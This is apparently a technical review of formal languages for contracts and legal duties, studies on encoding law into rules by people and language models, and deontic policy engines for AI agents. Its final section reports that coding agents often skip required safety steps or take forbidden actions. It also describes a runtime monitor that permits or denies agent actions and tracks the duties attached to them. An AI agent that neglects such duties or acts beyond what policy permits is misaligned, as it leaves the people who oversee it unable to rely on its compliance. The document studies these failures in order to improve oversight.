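CL is well suited to finding conflicting clauses. No state can be marked with both an obligation and a prohibition of the same action, and a drafter can declare that two actions, such as going west and going east, exclude each other. Prisacariu and Schneider proved that the logic is decidable, so a program can always determine whether a set of clauses is consistent.

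Deadlines are harder to express. An obligation in CL applies only to the next step, and actions have no durations or amounts. The simplest version of the invoice clause puts both into the names of the actions:

- [invoice] O_C(pay-100-in-14-days), where C is O(pay-105-in-7-more-days)

A drafter who lets each step stand for one day can count the days instead. Let "no-100" be any action that does not include paying €100, and "no-105" any that does not include paying €105:

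- [invoice · (no-100)¹³] O_C(pay-100), where C is [(no-105)⁶] O(pay-105)

If 13 days go by without payment, the debtor must pay on day 14. A debtor who pays on day 10 never comes under this obligation. If the debtor does not pay on day 14 and does not make the higher payment in the next six days, they must make it on day 21. The formula gives the right verdicts, but the debtor formally owes nothing for the first 13 days, so a program could not use it to list unpaid invoices.

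Prisacariu and Schneider's original version of CL, presented in *A Formal Language for Electronic Contracts*, had explicit operators for "always", "eventually" and "until", which they later removed from the syntax. *Literature Review* (2019) mentions an extension by Fenech and colleagues with relative time limits. CL does not name the parties. *An automatic tool for checking multi-party contracts* (2018) adds a party index to each obligation, permission and prohibition, and provides a program for checking the resulting contracts.

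### Hvitved's language: deadlines and blame

Hvitved, in *Contract Formalisation and Modular Implementation of Domain-Specific Languages*, compared eight earlier approaches to formalising contracts and found that only two even partially supported assigning blame. The contract specification language CSL, which Hvitved developed with Felix Klaedtke and Eugen Zălinescu, makes blame part of a contract's definition. A contract is a function that takes a trace of timestamped actions and returns a verdict, which is either "fulfilled" or a pair (t, B), where t is the time of the breach and B is the set of parties to blame.

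A breach at time t may depend only on what has happened up to t, so every obligation needs a deadline. "The debtor must pay eventually" is not a contract in this sense, because there is no moment at which the debtor has definitely failed. CSL therefore cannot express the hospital clause that sets no deadline for sharing a treatment plan.

If "and" joins two clauses, the earliest breach decides the verdict, and if two parties breach at the same moment, both are to blame. If "or" joins them, the latest breach decides it, because the party that failed last knew that the other option was no longer available. If either Alice or Bob could have fulfilled the contract but both miss the same deadline, Hvitved rejects both blaming the two of them and blaming neither, and excludes such contracts. CSL's type rules accept "or" only if at most one party can be to blame for the failure of either side.

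The invoice clause is, leaving out the sender and recipient of each payment:

- ⟨debtor⟩ Pay(a) where a = 100 due within 14D
- or ⟨debtor⟩ Pay(a) where a = 105 due within 7D after 14D

Both time limits count from the invoice. Once the creditor has sent it, the monitor returns the provisional verdict (22 March, {debtor}), which means the debtor will be in breach on that date if nothing else happens. The verdict changes to "fulfilled" if the debtor pays either €100 on 10 March or €105 on 20 March, so it does not distinguish a late payment from one made on time.

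In CSL, Hvitved deliberately treats a reparation as an ordinary choice and defines a breach as a failure from which the contract cannot recover. Hvitved argues that because the parties may have conflicting interests, a contract should not contain an unstated preference for the primary duty. A creditor who wants prompt payment should make late payment expensive. CSL thus treats reparations as prices, which is what critics of ⊗ chains objected to. This is reasonable for an invoice, but a company that wants to know how many customers pay late needs to count them separately.

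CSL has no special construct for waivers, but a drafter can make a waiver one of the events in the clause:

- ⟨debtor⟩ Pay(a) where a = 100 due within 14D
- or if Waive(c) where c = creditor due within 14D then fulfilment else ⟨debtor⟩ Pay(a) where a = 105 due within 7D

If the creditor waives the debt in the first 14 days, the waiver fulfils one side of the "or" and therefore the whole clause. Otherwise the debtor has 7 days from 15 March to pay €105. The drafter has to anticipate every waiver in this way, and this version does not allow one after 15 March.

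Hvitved's dissertation includes a small business management system, written in Haskell, that runs contracts in CSL. In 2012 or earlier, Hvitved looked at the descriptions of 14 commercial contract management products, and none appeared to use a dedicated contract language.

### Symboleo: obligations and powers with a life cycle

A contract in Symboleo is a template with parameters for the parties, amounts and deadlines. According to *Towards the LLM-Based Generation of Formal Specifications from Natural-Language Contracts* (2024), the grammar has about 70 rules. A specification starts with a model of the contract's subject matter, which lists its roles, assets and events. The main part contains obligations and powers, each with a condition and a result. In simplified notation, the invoice clause and a power to waive it are:

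- pay: invoiced → O(debtor, creditor, pays €100 within 14 days)
- pay-late: violated(pay) → O(debtor, creditor, pays €105 within 7 more days)
- waive: invoiced → P(creditor, debtor, discharged(pay))

O stands for an obligation and P for a power, not a permission. An obligation comes into effect when its trigger occurs, and the debtor can then fulfil or violate it. Another party with the relevant power can suspend, resume or discharge it. Each change of state is an event that can trigger other clauses. For example, violating "pay" triggers "pay-late".

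A debtor who pays €105 on 20 March has violated "pay" and fulfilled "pay-late", and both facts stay on record, which is more informative than CSL's single verdict. However, the notation does not show that the higher payment makes up for the delay. A duty to report the delay to a credit agency would have the same form, so an auditor looking for weakly compliant traces has to know which obligations are reparations.

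Powers specify who may change an obligation. Only the creditor can use "waive", so a message from the debtor's accounts department has no effect. By 17 March, "pay-late" is already in effect, so if the creditor discharges "pay" that day, the drafter needs to have included a second power to discharge "pay-late" too.

Work on Symboleo has concentrated on supply chain contracts, where automatic monitoring is useful because performing them involves many separate events. *A Web-Based Environment for the Specification and Generation of Smart Legal Contracts* (2025) describes a browser-based tool for writing specifications and generating smart contracts from them. Smart contracts are programs that carry out or monitor an agreement, usually on a blockchain.

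### ODRL: duties, consequences and remedies

The Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL) is a web standard recommended by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). It began as a language for rights in digital content. Developers of data spaces, in which organisations share datasets under agreed terms, have since adopted it. An ODRL policy contains permissions, prohibitions and obligations. Each of these rules names an action, such as reading or printing, and can also name a party, an asset and constraints such as a date.

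ODRL distinguishes an obligation from a duty attached to a permission. As Fornara (2026) explains, a permission applies only if the party has met its constraints and fulfilled its duties. If paying €100 is a duty attached to permission to use a dataset, a customer who never pays has no permission, but violates the policy only by using the data. If payment is an obligation, failing to pay is itself a violation. A "consequence" is a further duty for a party that fails to fulfil an obligation or duty, and a "remedy" is one for a party that violates a prohibition. The invoice clause therefore needs an obligation with a consequence:

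- obligation: Actor = debtor, Action = pay, Amount = 100, Date ≤ 15 March
- consequence: Actor = debtor, Action = pay, Amount = 105, Date ≤ 22 March

Salas, Pareti and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Comparison Semantics for ODRL*, give these rules a precise meaning by treating the record as a database table with one row per event. They start with a simpler version, ODRL Lite, without duties, consequences or remedies. A record violates an ODRL Lite policy if any of the following holds:

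- some event matches no permission
- some event matches a prohibition
- some obligation matches no event

Under the rule about permissions, a drafter has to permit everything that the policy requires. In one of their examples, Bob is obliged to read a book before a certain time and does so, but the record still violates the policy because no permission allows him to read the book. For the invoice, the drafter has to add a permission for each of the two payments.

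ODRL Lite also lacks a verdict for obligations that are still open. If an evaluator checks the record on 10 March and finds no payment, it reports a violation, even though the debtor still has five days to pay. An evaluator for ODRL Lite should therefore check an obligation only after its deadline, or report a separate "pending" status until then.

In the full version, an obligation with a consequence has a fixed timestamp as its deadline, so a program has to calculate the date, 15 March, when the creditor sends the invoice. Salas and colleagues describe a consequence as an action that can restore the validity of the record. On that reading, the consequence should be the whole €105. If an evaluator also kept the original €100 obligation in force, the debtor would owe €205, and the drafter would have to set the consequence at €5 instead.

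These questions are still open because ODRL has no official formal semantics. The W3C working group page *Evaluator* (2017) gave each duty one of two results, fulfilled or not fulfilled, which does not distinguish a debtor who still has time from one who is too late. Fornara and Colombetti (2018) extended ODRL with conditional obligations and used a general-purpose rule engine to track changes in their state. In 2025, Akaichi and colleagues still found it unclear how a program should reason about start times and deadlines in ODRL.

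A W3C community group is now writing a formal semantics for ODRL. Its draft, *Formal Semantics*, includes monitoring, where an evaluator compares policies with the actions parties have performed. Fornara reported in June 2025 that the group had accepted definitions of an evaluation request and of the "state of the world", the record that an evaluator checks. The draft was still in natural language in August 2025, according to Salas and colleagues. W3C's *ODRL Initiative* page still listed the semantics as a draft when W3C announced a July 2026 workshop on the future of ODRL.

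Salas and colleagues also use their semantics to compare policies. Before an exchange of data, a program can test whether the recipient's plans conflict with the provider's terms. *ODRL Policy Comparison Through Normalisation* (2026) builds on this work.

### The invoice clause in the four languages

The table shows how each language expresses the parts of the clause. The column for ODRL follows the semantics of Salas and colleagues.

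| | CL | CSL | Symboleo | ODRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | an earlier action | an earlier event in the contract | an event or a change of state | none, unless an extension adds one |
| Deadline | the next step, or a count of steps | an interval after an earlier event | a time limit in the obligation | a fixed date |
| Reparation | part of the obligation | an alternative, with "or" | a separate obligation, after a violation | a consequence |
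| Waiver | no construct | an event that the drafter adds to the clause | a power of the creditor | no construct |
| Verdict | violated or not, with no party named | fulfilled, or the date of the breach and who is to blame | the state of each obligation | valid or violated |

For an ordinary invoice, CSL seems the best choice if the parties mainly want to know who is in breach and when. Symboleo is better if they expect to change the terms during the contract or want a record of late payments. ODRL has the advantage of being a standard, but until its semantics is settled, two evaluators may give different results for the same policy. CL is more useful for finding contradictions in a draft contract than for monitoring payments.

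Legalese's language L4 gives each obligation a HENCE branch for performance and a LEST branch for breach. In the invoice example, the debtor must pay €100 within 14 days. If the debtor pays on time, the HENCE branch marks the contract as fulfilled. Otherwise, the LEST branch requires the debtor to pay €105 within 7 more days. L4 places the reparation next to the duty it follows, as CL does, but gives each a deadline. Legalese's *Advanced Course* teaches drafters to model grace periods, penalties and recurring obligations.

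### Auditing privacy duties

Thion and Le Métayer designed *FLAVOR*, a language for auditing logs after the fact. An obligation in FLAVOR consists of an expected event and a deadline event, and the expected event must occur first. An audit classifies each rule as satisfied, breached or pending. If a party breaches an obligation but then performs its reparation, the rule as a whole is satisfied.

In Thion and Le Métayer's contract example, a customer must pay €20,000 within two weeks of receiving some software, or else pay a further 5%. The formal version exposes an oversight in the contract, which sets no deadline for the higher payment, so the customer can never breach that part. Thion and Le Métayer suggest adding a deadline.

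Their encoding also mistakenly treats a payment on day 14 as late, because the deadline event is any event on day 14 or later and the program tests for the deadline before it tests for the payment. The program needs a log entry to detect the deadline, so if nothing happens after day 13, the obligation remains pending indefinitely.

FLAVOR suits privacy policies particularly well. In the main example, people who give a company their data choose how quickly it must answer their requests for access and when it must delete the data. They can forbid transfers to third parties, ask for notice of each transfer, or require their authorisation first. Each time the company collects someone's data, FLAVOR creates new obligations with that person's time limits. It does this with variables, which CL does not have.

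The audit program, about 400 lines of Haskell, can also report which part of a log no longer affects any pending obligation. The company can then archive or delete that part, which is useful if the log contains personal data.

### When the creditor blocks payment

Suppose the debtor sends €100 on 13 March, but the creditor has closed the account and the bank returns the money. No payment reaches the creditor by 15 March. The creditor caused the failure and should not be able to charge interest for it.

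None of the four encodings gives this result. In CSL, the party named in an obligation is responsible for the act even if that party is not in charge of it, so the debtor is to blame on 22 March. Symboleo records a violation of "pay" and brings "pay-late" into effect. In CL, the outcome depends on how the drafter models the closed account. If the state still has an outgoing arrow for paying, the debtor violates the obligation by not taking it. If closing the account removes the arrow, the formula O(pay-100) is false and the model no longer satisfies the contract, but nothing identifies the creditor as the cause.

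The ODRL standard requires that a party with a duty be able to perform it. Salas and colleagues implement this requirement by checking that the policy permits the action. A policy that permits the debtor to pay therefore passes the check even when the creditor's account is closed and the debtor cannot pay.

A record of only successful payments does not show whether a debtor who did not pay had tried to. *Synchronous Agents, Verification, and Blame* (2023) presents a logic that avoids this problem by using a separate trace for each party. A joint action succeeds only if both parties take part, and the two traces preserve failed attempts. The logic can express how far the parties must cooperate and not interfere with each other, so a checker can attribute a blocked payment to the creditor. W3C's draft semantics for ODRL also distinguishes attempting an action from requesting it, although its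 example concerns attempts at actions the policy does not permit.

In CSL, a drafter can get a similar result by adding an event for the attempt and a duty for the creditor:

- and if Offer(d) where d = debtor due within 14D then ⟨creditor⟩ Accept(c) where c = creditor due within 1D

If the debtor offers payment on 13 March and the creditor does not accept it by 14 March, this clause returns (14 March, {creditor}) and the original clause returns (22 March, {debtor}). Because "and" joins the clauses, the earlier breach determines the verdict, and only the creditor is to blame. The drafter could not put the creditor's duty in one side of the "or", because the two sides could then blame different parties.

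This assigns the blame correctly, but a breach in CSL ends monitoring of the contract, and the debtor still has the €100. To preserve the debt, the drafter could treat the refusal as an ordinary event that gives the debtor another 14 days to pay, but then the refusal would no longer count as a breach. Symboleo handles this case better because the drafter can give the debtor a power to suspend "pay" when the creditor refuses an offer, and the obligation can resume once there is an account to pay into.

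All these solutions need reliable evidence of the offer. Hvitved's model takes the trace as given and doesn't cover how the parties agree that an event happened. Hvitved points out that a dispute over a non-disclosure agreement is more likely to be about whether the employee disclosed something than about whether the agreement allowed it. Similarly, a creditor may deny that the debtor offered to pay, so the record of the returned transfer should come from the bank. In the database example, an engineer who locks a table that the agent has to copy is like the creditor who returns the transfer. To show that the lock blocked the agent, the log has to include the agent's failed attempts to read the table as well as the copies it completed.

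## From legal text to formal rules: cost and accuracy

A company that wants to check its processes against a real regulation first has to turn dozens of pages of legal text into formal rules. Any mistake in the rules will affect the verdicts, however good the logic is. A few studies have tested how well people translate legal text into rules, and more recent ones have given the task to language models.

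### A trial in telecommunications

The most detailed industrial test is a trial of Regorous, the checker that goes through every trace of a process model. Governatori ran the trial in May and June 2012 with a company subject to Australia's Telecommunications Consumer Protections Code. The company had reason to take part because a new version of the code was due to take effect that September, and from April 2013 operators had to attest their compliance every year.

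Governatori's team translated the section on complaint handling by hand. It has about 100 paragraphs and relies on about 120 defined terms. The result was 176 rules, 33 of which were definitions, and only seven priorities between rules. The rules contained these norms:

| Type of norm | Distinct norms | Including repeats under different conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement obligation, preemptive | 41 | 46 |
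| Achievement obligation, non-preemptive | 49 | 64 |
| Maintenance obligation | 11 | 13 |
| Punctual obligation | 5 | 5 |
| Prohibition | 7 | 9 |
| Permission | 9 | 16 |
| Reparation | 2 | 2 |

All but five of the 90 achievement obligations were persistent. For example, a supplier has two working days to acknowledge an emailed complaint, but the code also requires suppliers to acknowledge complaints in general. Governatori therefore treats the duty as continuing after the two days have passed.

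There are strikingly few reparations for a logic designed around them. One of Governatori's examples of a reparation in this code is also doubtful. The code requires suppliers both to resolve complaints fairly and to escalate them if the customer asks, and Governatori treats escalation as a less ideal alternative to a fair resolution. But escalation is triggered by the customer's request, not by a violation. If the two duties formed a chain, a supplier that resolved a complaint unfairly and then escalated it would be weakly compliant.

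The company had no process models, so the team drew them with staff who knew the code but had never modelled a process. Regorous then reported several areas where the existing processes violated the new code. The company already knew about some of these, but others were new to its business analysts, who accepted them as genuine problems. The team changed the processes and added some that the code required, which produced six models. Regorous checked five of them in seconds and took about 40 seconds for the largest, which had 41 tasks and 12 decision points.

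This is good evidence that the method can find real problems in a real company. However, Governatori does not list the breaches or say how many there were, so it is hard to judge how serious they were. Nobody checked the same processes independently, so the trial could not show how many breaches Regorous missed. The trial also covered only what staff said the company did, not how the company handled actual complaints.

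### GDPR rules in a Turin hospital

Amantea, Robaldo and colleagues (2022), in *Business process modelling in healthcare and compliance management*, applied Regorous to a hospital service in Turin that treats acutely ill patients at home. They modelled how the service admits and visits patients, and encoded selected provisions of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Part of their version of Article 6, in simplified notation, is:

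- r0: ⇒ O ¬process (maintenance)
- r1: consent ⇒ P process
- r1 > r0

Rule r0 has no conditions, so processing personal data is forbidden unless an exception applies. In one task of the admission process, a case manager fills in a form about the patient and collects the patient's consent. Regorous reports that the process complies if an analyst marks this task as involving both processing and consent, but reports a violation if the analyst marks only processing.

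The analyst still has to answer the hardest legal question, whether consent is valid. The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, but the encoding includes this definition only as a description attached to the term "GiveConsent". The analyst has to decide whether a signature meets it when, for instance, the emergency department urgently needs the patient's bed. The analyst also has to decide when processing begins. The case manager discusses the patient's condition with a doctor before collecting consent. If that discussion counts as processing, r0 makes it a violation unless the rules include another legal basis.

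Amantea and colleagues set all these inputs by hand because the new version of the service, with remote monitoring, was not yet running. Their study therefore shows that GDPR rules can be run against a realistic process model, but not that the hospital complied with the GDPR. They conclude that a legal expert still has to write the rules and the priorities between them. The method keeps the rules and the process model in separate files, so when the law changes, only the affected rules have to be changed.

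### How widely the tools are used

Most research in this field has gone less far than these two studies. López and Hildebrandt found that most of the 46 studies they reviewed presented concepts with a prototype. Most did not involve the intended users, such as lawyers in a compliance department, and most did not deal with changes in the law. People usually had to select the relevant documents, resolve ambiguities and extract the requirements by hand. The studies also used different laws and languages, so their results are hard to compare, and López and Hildebrandt call for common benchmarks.

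Only a few of the tools had been tested in realistic conditions on several cases. At least one tool has gone further since the review's search ended in 2017. López and Hildebrandt report that Danish government organisations now widely use software based on DCR graphs, a notation for specifying which activities require or exclude others. This is not an independent assessment, because the software came out of the project for which they wrote the review, but it is better evidence of practical value than another prototype would be.

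### The cost of encoding and the agreement between coders

Writing the rules is slow. Horner and colleagues cite anecdotal reports from large projects that an experienced coder can encode only four to five pages a day, with a serious risk of burnout. They add that a recent experiment confirms this rate. At that rate, a 100-page legal code would take one person 20 to 25 working days.

Cristani, Governatori and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability by design*, trained workshop participants and measured how long they took to encode legal texts in defeasible deontic logic. The time depended on the length of the text, the length of the chain of references to other provisions that the coder had to follow, and the coder's knowledge of the law and of encoding. Participants also encoded test scenarios, compared their own decision on each with the program's, and had to review the encoding if the two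 differed. This helps to find slips, but it cannot reveal a misreading of the law that the coder also applies to the scenario.

Their guidelines also replace some legal judgements with fixed rules. Coders must write every punishment as part of a reparation chain. One example law punishes anyone who causes a person's death with at least 21 years in prison. In a chain, serving that sentence would count as repairing the breach, which is the problem described earlier with the murderer's sentence.

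A company could save time by dividing a text among several coders, but only if their rules fit together. Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding legislation*, tested this with three legally trained research assistants, who encoded parts of the Australian Copyright Act for up to 7.5 hours in each of two weeks. In the first week, they worked without contact on four exceptions to copyright infringement. In the second week, they spent two hours agreeing on a list of terms, then worked separately on three other sections. The average similarity of their rules rose from 4.27% to 57.64%.

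Horner and colleagues give a more detailed breakdown of the same experiment:

| Agreement between coders | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, exact match | 0–10% | 30–56% |
| Terms, same meaning | about 50% | 85% |
| Rules, exact match | 0% | 10–30% |
| Rules, same meaning | about 3% | 26–53% |

Agreeing on terms first seems well worth two hours. However, the coders worked on different sections in the second week, and those may have been easier. Even then, at best about half of their rules had the same meaning. Some of the remaining differences came from vague or ambiguous wording. Witt and colleagues conclude that coders need to check such passages against case law, as well as checking the code itself.

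Published conventions for terms also conflict. The guidelines of Cristani and colleagues combine an adjective and its noun into one term, such as "divorced_spouse". Horner and colleagues instruct their language models to write them as separate terms, such as "complaint" and "urgent". If two teams each followed a different convention, a program could not combine their rules without a translation table.

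Errors in encoded law can be expensive. Witt and colleagues give the example of Australia's "robodebt" system, which calculated welfare debts automatically. Because of legal errors in the system, the government demanded payment of hundreds of thousands of debts that people did not owe, which led to a settlement worth more than 1.8 billion Australian dollars.

### Translation by language models

Before language models, Dragoni, Villata and colleagues extracted rules from part of the telecommunications code with a program that applied fixed grammatical rules. Horner and colleagues report that this method required many attempts, was sensitive to the format of the text, and did not save much time overall. They tested language models on 22 short passages from the same part of the code, for which experts had already written rules.

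DeepSeek-R1 first divided the text into passages. Long passages caused models to miss details, while short ones made it harder to keep terms consistent, so DeepSeek-R1 split only lists with more than two items. A second prompt, which included three worked examples, then instructed a model to choose the terms, work out the if-then structure, identify obligations and permissions, and write the rules.

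Horner and colleagues scored the output with six questions:

1. Do the rules cover the whole passage?
2. Is the rule syntactically valid?
3. Does it have the right meaning, without repeating another rule?
4. Are obligations, permissions and negations in the right places?
5. Are the conditions right?
6. Do the terms have clear names, and does the rule reuse existing terms where appropriate?

A rule scores one point for each of questions 2 to 6 that it passes, but scoring stops at the first failure. The score for a passage is the average over its rules, halved if the answer to question 1 is no. Suppose a model writes one perfect rule, which scores 5 out of 5, and one with the wrong conditions, which scores 3. The average is 4 out of 5, or 0.8, and it drops to 0.4 if the rules leave out part of the passage.

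They compared eight models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning models o3, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1. To compare the models with the grammatical method, they also counted how many generated rules fully matched an expert-written rule. Precision is the share of generated rules that matched, and recall is the share of the experts' rules that the method found.

| Method | Rules generated | Full matches | Precision | Recall |
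|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dragoni and colleagues | 41 | 24 | 59% | 67% |
| o3 | 57 | 36 | 63% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 47 | 31 | 66% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 47 | 32 | 68% | 62% |
| GPT-4o, all passages in one prompt | 36 | 29 | 81% | 56% |
| GPT-4o, with extra training on 44 other passages | 45 | 36 | 80% | 69% |

The best models therefore found about the same share of rules as the older method and produced fewer wrong ones. The comparison is rough because Dragoni and colleagues counted 36 rules in the experts' version, while Horner and colleagues counted 52. Measured against 52 rules, the older method's 24 matches would give a recall of 46%, so the improvement may be larger than the table shows.

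Other features of the test probably favoured the language models. Horner and colleagues improved the prompt after seeing mistakes on passages that they also used for scoring. They also evaluated the specially trained model on these passages after each round of training, and the best results came from the first round. A fairer test would use a different code. However, the comparison also counted some correct rules as errors because the experts' version was incomplete. For example, the code requires a supplier to explain how it prioritises complaints if a customer asks for urgent treatment. Some models wrote a rule for this, but the experts had not.

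In this comparison, the models labelled every obligation, permission and prohibition correctly. Their errors mostly involved conditions and terms:

- For the ban on closing a complaint without the customer's consent, one output contained the exceptions but not the ban.
- Some rules joined conditions with "and" where the code has "or".
- The models wrote "resolveIn15Days", "resolvedBy15Days" and "cannotResolveIn15Days" in different passages, where the experts always used "resolvable15Days".
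- A rule could depend on compliance with another clause, but the rules for that clause never produced the term for "complied", so the first rule could never apply.

The last two errors are the most serious for a compliance checker, because each rule looks correct on its own but the rules do not work together. When given a list of earlier terms, the models reused more terms, but often in the wrong places. Putting all the passages in one prompt helped a little, but the models then merged rules that should have been separate. Results also varied between runs, even with settings intended to prevent this.

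### Missing deadlines and reparations

The task covered only simple rules. Each rule had a set of conditions and one obligation, permission or prohibition. It had no obligation types, no ⊗ chains and no priorities, and deadlines appeared only in the names of terms. In this format, clause 2 of the database example might be:

- start ⇒ O finish-and-report-within-60-minutes

A program can derive from this rule that the agent has a duty, but not when the hour ends, whether the duty continues after a missed deadline, or whether a rollback repairs the breach. An expert would have to add this information. For complaint handling, the expert would have to revisit nearly every obligation, since Governatori's team had to classify 90 achievement obligations in that section alone. Reparation chains would take less work, because the team found only two.

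Horner and colleagues left out priorities because the text contained few, but even a few can matter. One example in their prompt forbids certain suppliers from disclosing personal information about a complaint, but requires them to disclose it if the industry's ombudsman asks. Without a priority, the two rules block each other, and a supplier that ignored the ombudsman would violate neither.

### Results from 2026

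Studies from 2026 have used newer models and other laws but have not filled this gap. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, asked nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to formalise ten provisions of EU law. Each result was a tree of conditions joined by "and" and "or". Such a tree gives a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the law prohibits a practice. The trees contain no duties with deadlines.

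Vernie and Grabmair used a logic solver to find every combination of facts on which two versions gave different answers, without assuming that any version was correct. Among the 304 pairs with enough conditions in common, about half disagreed on at least one case. Pairs with more conditions in common did not disagree noticeably less, so a reviewer who only compared the structure of the rules would miss many differences.

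One case concerned a system that infers people's race from their faces for police use. Four models' rules made it a prohibited practice under Article 5 of the EU AI Act, and four did not. The models had interpreted an exception for law enforcement differently, and legal commentators also disagree about its wording. Another disagreement came from an error by Kimi K2.5, which required two conditions in a rule on unfair contract terms where either one was enough. The method cannot find errors that all the models share. The models were also given only the text of each article, whereas a lawyer would consult definitions and guidance elsewhere, so the same models may do better with that material.

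Comparing the verdicts that rules produce is a more useful test than matching the rules against one expert version, since two sets of rules can look different and still produce the same verdicts. It also gives a lawyer specific cases to decide. A company could use the test to compare rules written by two people, or rules from before and after an amendment.

Smaller models still have trouble telling obligations, permissions and prohibitions apart. Kaewsawee et al. tested Mistral 7B on 443 rules from institutional policies, and it classified 86.9% of them correctly. It treated 22 of the 75 permissions as obligations, partly because "may" can express either permission or possibility. A simple statistical classifier based on word counts reached 90.3%.

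In *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification*, Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) added several rounds of checking. One AI agent wrote a scenario, a rule and a list of facts, and four others scored them for realism, form, logic and law. The agents repeated this until the average score passed a threshold. Human reviewers then selected 120 samples that seemed clear from the 400 that passed and examined them more closely.

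Some of these still contained serious legal errors. In one scenario, a company that provides medical checks for an employer may lawfully process workers' health data. The generated rule applied this permission to the whole programme, so it also allowed the employer's personnel department to use workers' anxiety scores and medication records. The rule was valid and consistent, but it did not record who was processing the data. In a contract language that names the party to each obligation, the drafter would at least have to consider who that is.

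The method worked best where a right depends on a short list of conditions. In one example, a customer asks a fitness app company for her data in a format that another service can use, and the company offers only screenshots and PDF summaries. The rule correctly established that she has a right to the data whatever the company does, but it did not specify when the company must provide the data or what it owes if it refuses.

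Nguyen and colleagues also found that the agents had difficulty with violations by omission, because they often failed to record the omission as a fact. This matters especially for achievement obligations.

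## Stating what an AI agent owes once a task has begun

An AI agent that plans as it goes has no process model to check in advance, so compliance checking depends on monitoring and auditing. Most monitors for agents decide whether to allow each action the agent proposes. This works for prohibitions, but some duties begin only after the agent has done something permitted. For example, an agent may use a secret key for a legitimate purpose and then fail to clean up, leaving the key where others can read it. The agent has then neglected a duty without taking any forbidden action.

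Such omissions seem to be common. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined coding agents on a benchmark that tests whether software works and is secure. Among GLM-5.3 runs that produced working software, 56.92% lacked a required safety step and 30.00% contained a forbidden action. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the figures were 45.60% and 33.52%. These are rough estimates, because another language model classified the problems. Many of the missing steps were security features that the agent left out of its code, such as a check that rejects expired login sessions, rather than duties under a written rule.

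### How an action creates a duty

In the earlier example of the door, unlocking it obliges an agent to lock it, and locking it obliges the agent to notify a manager. Kalala and colleagues explain how this works in the situation calculus, a logic in which a situation is the sequence of actions so far. Each situation has a set of alternatives, and a statement is obligatory if it holds in all of them. Every action produces a new set:

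- After an ordinary action, such as walking to the door, the alternatives are the old ones with the same action added. The agent's duties stay the same.
- After an obligation-producing action, such as unlocking the door, the alternatives are those where some other action has left the door locked. The door is actually unlocked, but it is locked in every alternative, so the agent ought to lock it.
- After an action that does what a duty required, such as notifying the manager, the duty ends.

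A program works out what the agent owes after a series of actions by going backwards through them, one at a time, to the initial situation. It needs only the record of actions and the rules, so this approach suits an agent without a process model.

However, the axiom for ending a duty seems too strong. To prove that a duty ends, Kalala and colleagues show that the required condition is false in every alternative to the new situation. By their definition, this makes the opposite obligatory, so once the agent has notified the manager, it ought to be the case that the manager has not received the notice. A defeater in defeasible logic avoids this because it blocks the old duty without creating a contrary one.

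### A duty attached to a permission

AgenticRei, the system presented in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, applies a similar idea to agents that use software tools. When an agent tries to call a tool or message another agent, AgenticRei reduces the request to a subject, an action and a resource. A policy engine then permits or prohibits the action. If no rule applies or the engine fails, AgenticRei denies the action. The language model has no part in the decision, which takes less than 10 milliseconds in the prototype.

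A permission can carry an obligation. One policy, in simplified form, is:

- permission: an agent may install software on a managed host
- attached obligation: the agent must notify the chief information security officer

When an agent asks to install something, the engine permits the installation and AgenticRei adds the duty's text to the installation result. The ObligationManager component registers the duty with a deadline and triggers an escalation if the agent has not fulfilled the duty by then.

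Here the permission triggers the duty, which AgenticRei registers before the agent receives the result. If the installation fails, the agent apparently still has to report software that was not installed. A drafter could avoid this by making the successful result the trigger.

The most complete example is a payments agent that must not make a high-value payment on its own authority. If the treasury approves the payment, the agent may make it but must then file a report with FinCEN, the US agency that collects such reports. If the customer belongs to an exempt class, a dispensation removes the duty to report, because the policy gives the dispensation priority over the obligation. The dispensation works more like an exception than a waiver of a duty already in force, since the customer's status is settled before the payment.

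As printed, the policy attaches the reporting duty to the wrong payments. The duty should cover payments above the reporting threshold, but the permission's only condition is the treasury's approval. A small payment would therefore require a report if approved, and would otherwise match no permission and be denied by the engine. Adding conditions on the amount would fix both problems, but the error shows how easily a drafter can give a duty the wrong trigger when it depends on a permission.

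### Where the deadline is written

The agent has 15 days to file the currency transaction report (CTR). The policy includes this limit only in a comment on the obligation: "File CTR with FinCEN within 15 days." The comment may help an agent that reads it, but it has no effect on the engine's reasoning. The engine would reach the same conclusions if the limit in the comment were 5 days. The obligation to notify the security officer has no time limit, even in its comment.

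The ObligationManager tracks deadlines, but the paper does not explain where they come from. Presumably a programmer sets them separately from the policy. A company would then have to keep the policy and the program consistent by hand, and an auditor who read only the formal policy could not tell when a duty was due.

Other systems include deadlines in their formal rules. *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (2026) uses a process notation in which one activity can make another pending, with a formal deadline. In its example, the user supplies the date, and a software robot carries out a "Deadline expired" activity exactly when that date arrives. AgenticRei could support deadlines in a similar way by storing the time limit as a number that the ObligationManager reads.

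### Leaving performance to the agent

AgenticRei separates issuing a duty from discharging it. It issues duties deterministically, so the same permission always produces the same duty. Discharge depends on the agent's later behaviour, which AgenticRei leaves to deadline tracking and audit. This division is sensible, but it means the company relies on the agent to remember its duties.

*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tested this kind of memory. Agents went through a simulated week of 80 steps, each with another activity to continue, and had to carry out 81 deferred tasks when a time or an event made them due. The best set-up scored 65.1% on a measure that penalises missed tasks and mistimed actions. Some tasks became due because of a change that an agent could discover only by checking a source such as its email. Even with a reminder every 30 simulated minutes, agents carried out only 15.8%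 of these. The newest model tested was GPT-5.4, so current agents may do better.

*OptionWorld* (2026), a benchmark for long-term assistants, includes cases where feedback specified a follow-up and the day for it. In one group of tests, the assistants made all 225 of these follow-ups before the deadline. They had more trouble noticing for themselves that an obstacle had gone and they could resume a task. If these results carry over, an agent is more likely to fulfil a duty when the system gives it the exact action and date.

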